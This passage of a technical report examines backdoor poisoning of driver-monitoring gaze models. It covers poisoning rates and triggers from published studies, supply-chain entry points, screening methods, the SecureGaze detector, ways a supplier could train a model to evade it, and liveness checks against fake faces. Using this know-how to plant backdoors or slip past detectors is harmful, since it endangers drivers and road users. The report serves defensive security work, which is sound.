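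The attack might not carry over from face recognition to gaze estimation, because a gaze model returns angles instead of picking one name from a list. The nearest evidence is a bachelor's thesis on head pose from Delft University of Technology, *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models* (Gulyás, 2025). Gulyás poisoned a model using Pandora, a collection of head pictures made for automotive research. The trigger was a gradual change in brightness across the whole picture, and the goal was to make the model report that the person faced forward, to within 10 degrees.

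The attack was weak when the labels were left correct. Gulyás put the trigger into every forward-facing picture, about 27 per cent of the collection, and the model then misreported 32 per cent of the people who were facing elsewhere. Changing the labels raised that to 91 per cent with only 10 per cent of the training set poisoned. The correct-label, or "clean-label", attack reached 76 per cent when the trigger was faint in training and strong in use. This makes the poisoning harder for a reviewer to find, because the training pictures contain only the faint trigger.

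It is unclear from Gulyás's thesis whether the poisoning made the models less accurate on normal pictures. The poisoned models were wrong by about 6 degrees on these pictures and the unpoisoned one by 2.74 degrees. But Gulyás divided the pictures into training and test sets differently for the poisoned and unpoisoned models, so the unpoisoned model may have had an easier test.

*SecureGaze* reports a more worrying result for gaze itself. The attack added a small red patch to pictures of people already looking close to the target direction and left the labels unchanged. The attack error was 0.72 degrees on one dataset and 2.45 degrees on GazeCapture. The two studies may differ because a compact patch is easier for a network to learn than a change in brightness, but nobody has tested both triggers on the same data. It would be unwise to assume that correct labels make a gaze model safe.

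Liveness detection, the usual defence against fake faces, also relies on a trained model. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how an attacker can hide features of a fake face in a picture of a live one without visibly changing it. A detector trained on such pictures lets certain fakes through. A manufacturer that adds liveness detection therefore has a second set of training data to protect.

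### Evidence from road-facing cameras

Researchers have done more work on backdoors in road-facing cameras, and have tested some of them on real vehicles. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used a particular arrangement of two traffic cones as the trigger. With 20 of the 3,626 training images poisoned, four kinds of lane-detection model misjudged the direction of the road by an average of 16 to 25 degrees when the cones were in the picture, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for clean models on the same pictures. The team then tried the attack on two unmanned vehicles, and one misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into the trees.

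They also made a version with correct labels, which exploits the way software shrinks pictures before training. The full-size picture looks normal and matches its label, but shrinking turns it into a different picture that contains cones and no longer matches. Cabin images are also shrunk before training, so a reviewer who looks only at the originals may approve pictures that the network never receives.

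Some false labels differ too little from the correct ones to be noticed. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) attacks a model that draws a box around each car ahead. Other software uses the height of the box to estimate the distance, since a car twice as far away looks about half as tall. If the box around a car 20 metres away is a fifth too short, the car appears to be 25 metres away. The attackers pasted a patch onto some of the cars in the training pictures and shrank those cars' boxes just enough to add about 5 metres to the estimated distance.

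When 4 per cent of the cars that suited the attack (592 boxes) were poisoned, 96 per cent of the boxes that the model drew on cars with the patch were closer in height to the false label than to the true one. The average distance error rose from 1.67 metres to as much as 5.51 metres in a model with half of the suitable cars poisoned, and it was at least 5 metres in every model with a success rate of 95 per cent or more. For a car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h, an error of 5 metres is a delay of 0.36 seconds.

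The standard score for such models barely changes under the attack. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough, and if the buyer's test pictures come from the same poisoned collection, their labelled boxes have shrunk too. Gaze labels have the same weakness, since nobody can check them by eye to within a few degrees.

Shahzad and colleagues also found that bigger networks are easier to poison. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time on the smallest version of one model and 87 per cent on a larger version. Driver monitors usually run on modest computers, which suit small networks, and this might give them a little protection. However, the attack also became effective on small networks at higher poisoning rates. All the tests used stored pictures with a digital patch, and none involved a car.

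A pasted patch is easy to spot. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a type of AI that generates realistic images, to add a splash of mud or a traffic cone to road scenes. They put it where a change would affect the lane model most. With 1 per cent of the images poisoned, the model placed 64 per cent of the points on the lane markings where the attacker wanted them. With 10 per cent poisoned, it placed 74 per cent there, about the same as its accuracy on normal pictures.

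The attack was less effective outdoors, working 57 per cent of the time on 100 photographs of real cones taken on closed roads by day and by night. The attackers also gave themselves a large advantage, since they had access to the original training data and knew which model the victim would use.

### What half a per cent amounts to

Suppose a maker has 100,000 labelled cabin images and an attacker has poisoned 500 of them, or 0.5 per cent.

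The in-car dataset that Cheng and colleagues built has about 358 images of each person, so one or two participants would contribute 500 images. An attacker could add that many without editing any pictures by sending two people to the recording sessions with the same badge on their caps and then changing the labels.

A reviewer who examines 100 images at random has a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one of the 500 poisoned images. The reviewer then has to recognise it, which clean-label poisoning makes very difficult.

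The poison can also be much more concentrated in some images than the overall rate implies. If 5,000 of the 100,000 images show people looking close to the attacker's target, an attacker who alters 500 images, all from that group, poisons one in ten of them. In the experiments by Dao and colleagues, the poisoned images made up 0.29 per cent of the whole set but 10 per cent of the pictures of one person.

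| Experiment | What the model does | Poisoned share | Result with the trigger | Trigger used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Recognises faces | 0.01% (57 images) | About 90% get the false name | Drawn glasses |
| Dao and colleagues | Recognises faces | 0.29% (30 images) | 66–99% get the false name | Real sunglasses |
| Han and colleagues | Finds lanes | 0.55% (20 images) | Road direction wrong by 16–25° | Inserted cones |
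| Liao and colleagues | Finds lanes | 1% (177 images) | 64% of lane points move as intended | Painted object |
| Shahzad and colleagues | Finds cars | 4% of suitable cars (592 boxes) | 96% of boxes shrink | Pasted patch |
| Gulyás | Estimates head pose | 5% | 90% of turned heads reported as facing forward | Brightness change |

A poisoning rate of half a per cent is higher than the face-recognition attacks needed and about the lowest in the table for lane detection. For head pose, the task closest to a driver monitor's, the lowest rate was ten times as high. So 500 images might well be enough to plant a backdoor in an infrared gaze model, but these experiments do not establish it.

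### Where poison can enter the supply chain

Developers usually build a driver-monitoring model with images and software from several sources, and what an attacker can do depends on which of those sources they can access.

Whoever publishes a dataset controls its images, its labels and often its test set. *6DAttack* (2025), a backdoor attack on software that estimates the position and orientation of objects, assumes that the attacker has no access to the victim's training process and only publishes a poisoned dataset or model online. The attacker doesn't control how much other data the victim mixes in. If the victim combines 20,000 downloaded images with 80,000 of its own, the attacker has to poison 2.5 per cent of the download to reach 0.5 per cent overall.

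A labelling contractor may be able to change only the labels. Han and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars commonly outsource labelling, and that a malicious contractor could easily poison the result. The contractor can pick something that already appears in the pictures, such as one style of glasses, and mislabel everyone who wears it, but cannot add a new object, such as a badge on a cap. Labels for closed eyes or facial landmarks are easier to falsify one at a time than gaze labels, which come from measured positions and not from a person's judgement. If the contractor also runs the recording sessions, it controls everything, including the sticker positions and what the participants wear. The maker's own staff could do the same, and Chen and colleagues argue that one compromised member of an in-house data team is enough.

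Synthetic images let a maker show rare situations, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, without staging them. The program that draws the picture also writes the label, so someone who tampers with it can change both so that they still match, and there is no original photograph to compare them with. Liao and colleagues needed only about three minutes to make their 177 poisoned images. The image generator could also have a backdoor itself, in which case its training pictures could be wrong even if nobody had edited them. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisoned a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video, so that a rider who carried the trigger vanished from the predicted scene.

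A downloaded pre-trained model gives the attacker the most freedom. Makers often start with a network that someone else has trained on millions of pictures, then train it further on their own pictures. The attacker can alter the network's internal settings directly, which leaves no poisoned pictures for the maker to find. An image encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into a compact description. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, one compromised encoder passes its backdoor on to every task built on it. In a driver monitor, gaze, eye closure and liveness detection might all share an encoder. The maker's further training may weaken the backdoor, but relying on that would be risky.

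Images from customers' cars are the reverse case, because a driver can put anything in front of the camera but does not choose the label. If the maker's staff label the images correctly, the driver is limited to clean-label poisoning. If the maker uses its current model to label them to save money, an object which that model already misidentifies enters the next training set with the wrong label, and the new model learns the same mistake. Collecting from many cars limits the influence of any one driver. If the maker collects ten images from each of 10,000 cars, poisoning 0.5 per cent of them takes 50 drivers with the same trigger. The experiments described above did not test this route, so how well it would work is unknown.

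### Has it happened?

There is no confirmed case of a poisoned model in a production vehicle. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* reported in March 2024 that neither the media nor earlier research had recorded any poisoning incident, but one may have occurred since.

Nobody has found a case of a poisoned driver monitor. This suggests that crude poisoning is rare, because people would probably notice a monitor that worked badly for everyone, but it is much weaker evidence that backdoors are rare. After a crash, the car's records would show that the monitor had judged the driver attentive, as they would after an ordinary misreading or a false face. To find the backdoor, an investigator would have to suspect that an object in the cabin had triggered it and work out which one. Still, the main reason nobody has found a case may be that most people who want to silence a driver monitor have much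 easier ways to do it.

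## Screening training data and finished models for poisoning

A manufacturer needs to check for poisoning both in the images and labels before training and in the finished model. Checks on the data cannot reveal a backdoor inside a downloaded network, and a search of the finished model gives little indication of who planted any backdoor it finds. The table lists the checks in the order a team would make them.

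| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record of origin | Data from unknown or unapproved sources | Poison from an approved source |
| Hashes and signatures | Changes made after the publisher signed the data | Poison already there at signing |
| Double labelling | Labels that are wrong by more than the measurement error | Clean-label poisoning |
| Outlier and duplicate searches | Groups of odd pictures, repeated labels, copies with conflicting labels | Poison that blends in with clean pictures |
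| Accessory tests on the model | Triggers that resemble an object in the test set | Make-up, rare objects, most combinations |
| Search for hidden triggers | Triggers that pull every gaze to one direction | Triggers whose effect varies from picture to picture |

### Recording where the data came from

The team should record who took and labelled each batch of pictures, what software processed it and when it arrived. These records let the team refuse data from unknown sources and, if a model later turns out to have a backdoor, remove everything that came from the same source as the poisoned pictures. They do not detect poison. They must identify the individual participant and recording session, because one or two participants can supply enough pictures for an attack.

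A hash function turns a file into a short code, called a hash, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The publisher of a dataset can calculate a hash for every file and sign the list with a secret key. The buyer recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. A mismatch shows that a file changed after the publisher signed the list, whether on the download server or on the buyer's computers.

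A matching hash does not show that the data was clean to begin with, since a dishonest labeller's work gets the same valid signature as everyone else's. Gaze labels need extra care because they are calculated from measured positions. If the publisher signs only the finished labels, an attacker can change a sticker's stored position before the labels are calculated, and every hash will still match. Signing the measurements on the day they are taken prevents most of this tampering.

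### Labelling everything twice

In double labelling, two people who don't work together label the same pictures, and the team investigates any disagreements. This works well for labels that a person can judge by eye, such as whether the eyelids are closed. For gaze labels, someone else can instead measure the sticker positions again and recalculate the labels. This takes little work because there are far fewer stickers than pictures, and it would expose a sticker whose stored position is 10 centimetres out.

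The comparison has to be numerical. A quick scan of a dataset can expose some cruder attacks on object detection, according to Shahzad and colleagues, but is less likely to reveal slightly shrunken bounding boxes. A gaze label that is wrong by 6 degrees looks fine to a reviewer, but comparing it with a second measurement reveals the error if the two normally agree to within 1 degree.

Inspecting labels does not expose clean-label poisoning, because the labels match the pictures. *HalluProbe* (2026) and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) both conclude that checks relying on inconsistent labels miss it. Inspecting the pictures more closely may not help either, because some poison, such as that in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, is invisible. Reviewers should at least look at the scaled-down pictures that the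 network trains on, not only the originals.

*Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "clean-label" attack on gaze models that, despite its name, changes labels. It takes pictures whose labels are already close to the attacker's target and changes those labels to match the target exactly. Measuring the gaze angle again might not reveal a change of a degree or two, but the attack also leaves many pictures with identical labels, which are easy to find.

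### Searching for odd pictures and labels

The simplest way to search for poisoning is to chart how often each label occurs. Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Follow My Eyes*, poisoned models that predict the path a person's eyes will take across a scene. When they gave every poisoned example the same false path, sharp peaks appeared in ordinary charts of the data, even when only 2.5 per cent of it was poisoned. The position of the nose differs from picture to picture, so genuine gaze labels rarely repeat exactly, and 500 identical labels would produce a similar peak. An attacker who knows about the check can avoid it by varying each false label slightly.

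A search for duplicates can find pictures that an attacker copied and then altered. Even untampered cabin recordings contain many near-duplicates, because participants hold their gaze for a few seconds, so the team should look for nearly identical pictures whose labels differ. This search misses altered pictures if the attacker replaced the originals instead of adding copies.

Outlier searches usually involve training a model on the suspect data and examining its features, the numbers the network uses internally to represent each picture. Poisoned pictures may form a separate group. The weakness of this method is that the model has already learned from the poison. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured the effect of this weakness using an attack that changes 3 per cent of the labels in a set of 50,000 small pictures but none of the pictures themselves.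 For each picture, they counted how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different label.

The test's score is the probability that it ranks a poisoned picture as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. For a backdoor that made the model classify dogs as cats, the score was 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from a public image network trained without the dataset's labels.

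A gaze team could check labels in the same way, by measuring how many degrees each picture's label differs from the labels of its nearest neighbours. But a general image network may group faces by person or lighting, so that neighbouring pictures show people looking in quite different directions. An older gaze model trained on trusted data might provide better features, though Dey and Islam tested only classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes.

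Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, report some of the best results for finding poisoned pictures. Their method approximates each picture's features with a mixture of features from trusted pictures of the same class, then examines the remainder. These remainders tend to point the same way for poisoned pictures but vary for clean ones. Across twelve attacks, some of them clean-label, the method caught over 99.5 per cent of poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged under 2 per cent of clean ones. It needed about 30 trusted pictures per class.

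At those rates, screening 100,000 pictures of which 500 are poisoned would leave two or three poisoned pictures and discard up to 1,990 clean ones. Losing 2 per cent of the data matters little unless the discarded pictures mostly show people with unusual glasses or facial injuries, for whom the monitor already works less well. But the method examines each class separately and looks for one that differs from the rest, and gaze has no classes. A team could divide gaze directions into zones and treat each as a class, but it would have to test for itself how well that works.

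Other attacks are much harder to detect. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a detector designed for clean-label attacks missed most of the 20 correctly labelled poisoned pictures and flagged many clean ones.

A better detection score doesn't guarantee a safer model, so the team has to test the model itself after deleting the suspicious pictures and retraining. Dey and Islam found that another method scored higher than theirs on two of four backdoors. But after retraining, it left 2.6 times as much of the dog-to-cat attack working as theirs did. Their own method left about a quarter of the attack working on three of the four backdoors.

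### Testing with everyday accessories

The most direct way to test a finished model is to have someone sit in the car and look at a series of marked points, first with a bare face and then wearing different glasses, hats and masks. Ordinary glasses may make the gaze estimates noisier, but a backdoor with a fixed target pulls them all towards one direction, as the paper tape did. The test should use the car's own infrared camera, because an object can look different under infrared light.

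The difficulty is choosing what to try. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, developed a way to narrow the search. They planted backdoors in 50 face-recognition networks, each with a different accessory as the trigger, and collected 50 similar but not identical accessories to test with. The search has two steps:

1. A program calculates a pattern that makes the network give many different faces the same name. The pattern is usually a coloured smudge that resembles no real object.
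2. For each accessory, the program finds the position and size at which it best matches the smudge, pastes it onto clean faces and counts how many get the wrong name.

The method ranked the right type and colour of accessory among its top five candidates for 74 per cent of the networks. Brute force, which means pasting on every accessory at many positions and sizes, did so for 56 per cent. When the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the figures fell to 68 and 38 per cent, respectively.

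Some backdoors are triggered only by two objects together, such as a hat and a bow tie. Fifty accessories make 1,225 pairs, which is too many to try on real people. The guided search identified 20 per cent of these triggers and brute force identified none. Most of the wrong pairs the search returned also worked as triggers, and 80 per cent of all the pairs it returned fooled the network more than 80 per cent of the time.

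The method is less useful for deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all. At one setting it flagged 94 per cent of the poisoned networks but also half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to accidental triggers, objects that confuse a network although nobody intended them to. A network with an accidental trigger still needs fixing, for example if a driver monitor reports anyone in green sunglasses as attentive.

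Passing an accessory test rules out only the tested objects as triggers. Chen and colleagues' backdoor, for example, responded to only one particular pair of glasses. Some triggers are not objects, such as the subtle make-up that *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes as a trigger for face recognition.

### Why detectors built for classifiers fail on gaze

Defenders can search a model for hidden triggers without a list of objects to test. The usual method for classifiers is to calculate, for each possible answer, the smallest change to the pictures that makes the model give that answer every time. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

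Screening a face-recognition network with 100 names takes 100 such searches. A gaze model's output is continuous, so it has no fixed list of answers to test. Dividing a range of 120 by 80 degrees into one-degree squares would require 9,600 searches, which would take almost a week at one minute each. Using larger squares would be faster but could miss the attacker's target.

Classifiers and gaze models also produce their answers differently. In both, the last feature layer outputs a list of numbers, h, one per neuron. A classifier uses h to calculate a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. A few neurons can push one class's score above the rest, whatever the other neurons output. Many detectors look for those few neurons, and some defences remove them.

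A gaze model has no such contest. It calculates each angle as a weighted sum:

g = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ + b

where the weights w and the constant b are fixed after training. Every neuron contributes to the result, so there is no small group to find or remove. When Du and colleagues tried removing neurons that were inactive on clean pictures, the average error on pictures with the trigger went from 15.9 degrees to 16.8.

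*SecureGaze* adapted two detectors built for classifiers to gaze models by having their search also solve for the target gaze direction. The adapted detectors scored between 0.39 and 0.53 at telling poisoned models from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own detector, built for gaze models, scored 0.998 on one dataset and 0.986 on another.

### How the SecureGaze detector works

The detector needs the finished model and a set of trusted, correctly labelled pictures, but not the model's training data. It relies on the fact that a backdoor with a fixed target makes different people appear to look in the same direction.

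1. **Build a trigger generator.** This is a small neural network that takes a clean picture and returns an altered one. Because it can alter each picture differently, it can imitate a fixed patch as well as a trigger that changes from picture to picture.

2. **Minimise the variance of the output.** The detector trains the generator to make the model's gaze estimates for all the altered pictures as similar as possible. It doesn't have to guess the attacker's target, because the estimates converge on it if there is one.

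3. **Reproduce the backdoor's effect inside the network.** The weighted sum can also be written as g = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α + b, where α is the angle between the list of features and the list of weights. The ratio of angle variance compares how much α varies with and without the trigger:

   RAV = variance of α with the trigger / variance of α without it

The detector averages this ratio over the horizontal and vertical gaze angles. In models poisoned by four different attacks, it was between 0.03 and 0.05. The detector therefore trains the generator to make the ratio small.

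4. **Keep the change small.** A third term penalises the total difference between the altered pictures x′ and the originals x. The generator minimises

   20 × output variance + 800 × RAV + average size of the change

5. **Mask the sensitive pixels.** Without this step, the generator smears the eyes. That removes the information the model needs and makes its estimates similar even if there is no backdoor. The detector measures how strongly each pixel affects the estimate, scales this sensitivity T to between 0 and 1, and blends the generator's picture M(x) with the original:

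   x′ = M(x) × (1 − T) + x × T

   Pixels around the eyes stay close to the original, which pushes the search towards the rest of the picture.

6. **Compare the change with a threshold.** A poisoned model needs only a small change, because the attacker has already taught it to respond to one. The researchers measured the average change for ten clean models and set the threshold two standard deviations below the mean. The detector flags any model that needs less.

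7. **Repair the model.** The generator adds its version of the trigger to the trusted pictures, which keep their correct labels. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, on these and the unaltered pictures teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

Without the internal ratio, the detector flagged every model, clean or poisoned. Lowering the ratio's weight from 800 to 600 raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 11 of the 20 clean models.

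### How well it works

The researchers tested the detector on 200 poisoned and 40 clean models. For each of two datasets, MPIIFaceGaze (45,000 pictures of 15 people using laptops) and GazeCapture, they trained 20 clean models and 20 with each of five backdoor attacks. The detector's average accuracy was 92.5 per cent on MPIIFaceGaze and 94.5 per cent on GazeCapture. It missed only one of the 200 poisoned models, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms.

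Repair worked well on these models. The table gives the average angle between the estimated and true gaze on pictures with the trigger.

| Trigger | MPIIFaceGaze, before | After repair | GazeCapture, before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch, false labels | 14.8° | 3.59° | 20.0° | 3.65° |
| Red patch, labels near the target | 15.4° | 2.51° | 9.85° | 3.20° |
| Pattern that changes with the picture | 14.4° | 3.50° | 10.6° | 3.77° |
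| Slight warping | 15.9° | 3.29° | 9.55° | 3.66° |
| Invisible noise | 14.4° | 4.12° | 19.4° | 3.90° |

For comparison, a clean model's error on MPIIFaceGaze was 2.35 degrees. Repair also largely disabled the paper-tape trigger. With the tape on, the four participants' gaze estimates again formed separate clusters for the corners of the screen.

The search took 12 minutes per model on a desktop computer with a good graphics card, and the repair took another 100 seconds. A maker has to do this only once before release, so the time and hardware needed are no reason to skip it.

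The tests favoured the detector in one respect, because the trusted pictures were a random tenth of the collection that supplied the training pictures and so showed the same people in similar conditions. A carmaker checking a purchased model would have to use its own pictures, which would show other people. It would also need new settings and a new threshold for its infrared camera, which means training about ten models on data it is confident is clean. The researchers themselves had to change the settings for head pose.

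The accuracy of DRMGuard, the detector's predecessor by the same four researchers, varied between tests. Du and colleagues found that it was 95 per cent accurate on MPIIFaceGaze but 70 per cent on ColumbiaGaze, a smaller dataset, where it missed 2 of 10 poisoned models and flagged 4 of 10 clean ones. It also missed 3 of 10 poisoned models built on MobileNetV1, a compact network for mobile devices. Driver monitors tend to use compact networks too, so a maker should measure the detector's accuracy on its own design.

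### Attacks that the detector can miss

An attacker who controls the training program, such as the supplier of a finished model, can train the model to evade the detector. The researchers simulated this by adding a training penalty that pushed the ratio of angle variance towards 1. A strong penalty cut detection accuracy from 92.5 to 67.5 per cent. If the detector still flagged 3 of the 20 clean models, it must have missed 10 of the 20 poisoned ones.

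The penalty also weakened the attack, raising the attack error from 1.5 to 10.8 degrees. *SecureGaze* considers an attack that inaccurate to be ineffective. This may be too optimistic for a driver monitor, because an attacker who wants to suppress a distraction warning does not have to hit the target precisely. The estimates were still 12.8 degrees from the true gaze on average, and an upward error of half that could move the estimated gaze out of Area 3.

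The researchers acknowledge that the method may also miss large triggers. A face mask changes many more pixels than a piece of tape, so a model triggered by a mask might need a change above the threshold and pass as clean.

The detector also relies on the trigger always producing roughly the same output. *6DAttack* instead trained models to shift an object's estimated position and orientation by a set amount. A gaze backdoor could do the same by raising every estimate by 20 degrees. The estimates would still vary with the driver's eye movements, so they would not converge, but a gaze 35 degrees down would register as 15 degrees down and no longer count towards the warning.

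Romero and colleagues provide some evidence that this would work. They adapted the detector to their eye-path models and tested it on backdoors whose output depended on the scene. The ratio of angle variance was between 0.14 and 0.25 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for a clean one, so the detector could not tell them apart. The comparison with gaze is imperfect because these models also take a written instruction, which gives the detector more to search. Still, if a model passes the detector, that is mainly evidence against backdoors with a single target.

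### What a flag means

On MPIIFaceGaze, the detector caught 20 of 20 poisoned models for each attack and flagged 3 of 20 clean ones. How often a flag is right also depends on how common poisoned models are:

| | If 1 model in 100 is poisoned | If 1 model in 5 is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 2,000 | 100 |
| Poisoned models, all flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Clean models | 1,980 | 80 |
| Clean models flagged (15%) | 297 | 12 |
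| Share of flags that are right | 20 of 317, or 6% | 20 of 32, or 63% |

Nobody knows what proportion of models are poisoned. One in 100 may well be too high an estimate for models that a maker trained on its own carefully recorded data, while one in 5 might be reasonable for models downloaded from an anonymous publisher.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 20 clean models. The 3 false alarms are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent. If 1 model in 100 is poisoned, the share of flagged models that are actually poisoned could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent.

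### What to do with a flagged model

The team should stop the release and keep copies of the model, its training data and the generator's altered pictures. At 6 per cent, a flag is too weak to accuse a supplier, but it justifies a few days' work because the model may go into a million cars.

If the team has the training data, the best next step is to retrain the model several times from different random settings. A model trained on poisoned data should be flagged nearly every time. A false alarm is more likely to disappear, since the researchers' clean models all trained on the same data and 17 of 20 passed. If each clean model independently has a 15 per cent chance of being flagged, the probability of poisoning in the 1-in-100 case rises from 6 per cent after one flag to 75 per cent after three in a row.

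The team should decide in advance how many times to retrain. If it keeps retraining until a model passes, it may eventually release a poisoned model that the detector missed.

Du and colleagues average the model's estimates for the altered pictures to find the attacker's likely target. A target on the road ahead would be particularly suspicious. A compact mark on the cheek suggests a planted trigger, but changes around the eyes could mean either that the trigger is a pair of glasses or that the search has merely hidden the eyes. The team can make a real object that resembles the pattern and try it on people in the car.

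If the object works, the team should search the training pictures for the same pattern and use the record of origin to trace where the matching pictures came from. It should then remove everything from that source, including pictures that look clean, and train a new model. If the poisoned model started from a downloaded network, the new one needs a different starting point.

Repair is quicker but less dependable. It teaches the model to ignore the trigger that the generator found, but the model may have others. Plain fine-tuning on clean pictures worked almost as well for one gaze backdoor, leaving an error of 4.32 degrees compared with DRMGuard's 3.29. But when *6DAttack* tried fine-tuning on object position, the trigger still produced a wrong answer every time. A repaired model has to pass the accessory tests, the trigger search and the ordinary accuracy tests again, and the team has to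 find the source of the poison before it trains the next version.

A buyer who has only the finished model cannot retrain it, but can ask the supplier to share the training data or to retrain the model while the buyer's staff watch. If the supplier refuses both and the flag remains unexplained, the buyer should reject the model.

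## Telling a live, attentive driver from a fake one

Even a gaze model with no hidden fault measures whatever face is in front of the camera. If that face is a photograph of someone watching the road, the model accurately reports a gaze towards the road. The safety system also needs evidence that the face is alive, that it belongs to the person in the driver's seat, and that this person is paying attention.

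### Why carmakers added cameras

Early Level 2 systems checked for a driver by measuring torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel. Torque shows that something is pushing or pulling on the wheel but not where the driver is looking, so a driver can pass the check with one hand on the wheel while reading a phone in the other. An attentive driver may also get a warning, because hands that rest evenly on the wheel on a straight road produce almost no torque. Hilotin (2026), in *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y cars*, reports that China's market regulator considered torque unreliable evidence that a driver is watching the road, a finding that led to a recall that August.

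*Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (American Automobile Association, 2022) compared two cars that monitored the driver with an infrared camera, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, with two that did so through the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. The Tesla had a cabin camera but did not yet use it to monitor the driver.

Four researchers drove each car on a Californian toll road at 63 mph, by day and by night. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic, and another car drove just ahead. For ten minutes, the driver let go of the wheel and looked either at its lower edge, with head up, or down at the centre console. When the car gave a warning, the driver looked at the road for about five seconds, then looked away again. For another ten minutes, the driver tried to avoid warnings using only head, eye and steering movements.

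| Average time between warnings | Camera | Steering wheel only |
|---|---|---|
| Driver simply looks away | 7 s (0.2 km at 65 mph) | 57 s (1.7 km) |
| Driver tries to avoid warnings | 135 s (3.9 km) | 339 s (9.9 km) |

The steering-based systems also differed in how long they took to warn the driver. The Tesla took 37 to 39 seconds every time, while the Hyundai took anywhere from under 20 seconds to about two minutes.

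The cameras were much better in both tests, but deliberate evasion lengthened their warning interval about 19-fold. Liveness detection would not have helped, because the faces were real. A running total of glances away from the road might have helped, because the drivers had to keep glancing up to avoid warnings. AAA expected owners to get better at evasion with practice. The tests covered only two cars of each type, all from 2020 or 2021, so the figures are not a guide to current systems.

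A driver who uses a likeness of a face doesn't need to keep glancing up. Some drivers in China were doing this by June 2026, according to Pakistan Today.

### Accepted fakes and rejected drivers

A liveness check can accept a fake or reject a real person. The international standard for testing such checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines a rate for each error. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), they are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

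APCER = fakes of one kind that the check accepts / all attempts with that kind of fake

BPCER = real presentations that the check rejects / all real presentations

Error rates need to be measured separately for each kind of fake because an average can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems tested with ten kinds of fake. One catches nine kinds every time but never catches the tenth, so it detects 90 per cent overall. The other catches 85 per cent of every kind. The first has the better average but is less secure, because attackers will find the tenth kind and use only that. For the same reason, ISO/IEC warns that error rates measured on one set of fakes don't carry over to another.

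The maker can change the score at which the check rejects a face so that it accepts fewer fakes but rejects more real faces, or the reverse. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a test by the US standards institute NIST, therefore reported the share of fakes each algorithm accepted when it rejected 1 per cent of real faces, and the share of real faces it rejected when it accepted 1 per cent of fakes.

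A check that wrongly rejects a real user 1 per cent of the time may be acceptable for unlocking a bank account once a day, but a driver monitor has to repeat the check for as long as the car is moving. If it runs once a minute, it raises a false alarm about every 100 minutes, and the chance of at least one in an hour is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 per cent. Suppose that one driver in a thousand uses a fake. Out of 1,000 one-hour trips, about 452 will have a false alarm and one will have a fake. To cut false alarms to one in 100 hours, the check could wrongly reject a live driver only once in 6,000 attempts.

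Requiring three failures in a row cuts a 1 per cent false rejection rate to one in a million (0.01³) only if each failure is independent of the last. A 1 per cent rate could mean that every driver fails one check in a hundred, or that one driver in a hundred fails every check, perhaps because of unusual glasses. The three-failure rule would help in the first case, but it would still reject a driver who fails every check. A maker therefore needs the rejection rate for each driver as well as the average.

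Tests on phones suggest that the rate at which a liveness system rejects real users can depend on the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 21 systems on three smartphones. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, one system accepted no fakes and stayed within the limit of 3 per cent rejected users on both Android phones, but exceeded it on an iPhone. Even a 3 per cent rate would mean a false alarm about every 33 minutes in a car that checked once a minute.

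### Infrared reflectance

Skin, paper and silicone reflect different shares of the infrared light that falls on them. The brightness of a small patch of a face is roughly

I = ρL cos θ / d²

where ρ is the share of light reflected, L is the strength of the lamp, θ is the angle at which the light hits the surface and d is the distance from the lamp. One brightness value does not reveal ρ, because a dark material close to the lamp can look the same as a lighter one further away. If two lamps of different wavelengths sit side by side, the angle and distance cancel out:

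I₁ / I₂ = ρ₁L₁ / ρ₂L₂

The maker knows the strength of its lamps, so this ratio shows how the material's reflectance changes with wavelength. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (Heusch, George and colleagues, 2020) used differences between images at several short-wave infrared wavelengths, which are longer than those cabin cameras record. In the laboratory, its best detector caught almost every impersonation attempt while rejecting few real people. It was less reliable against disguises meant only to hide the wearer's identity.

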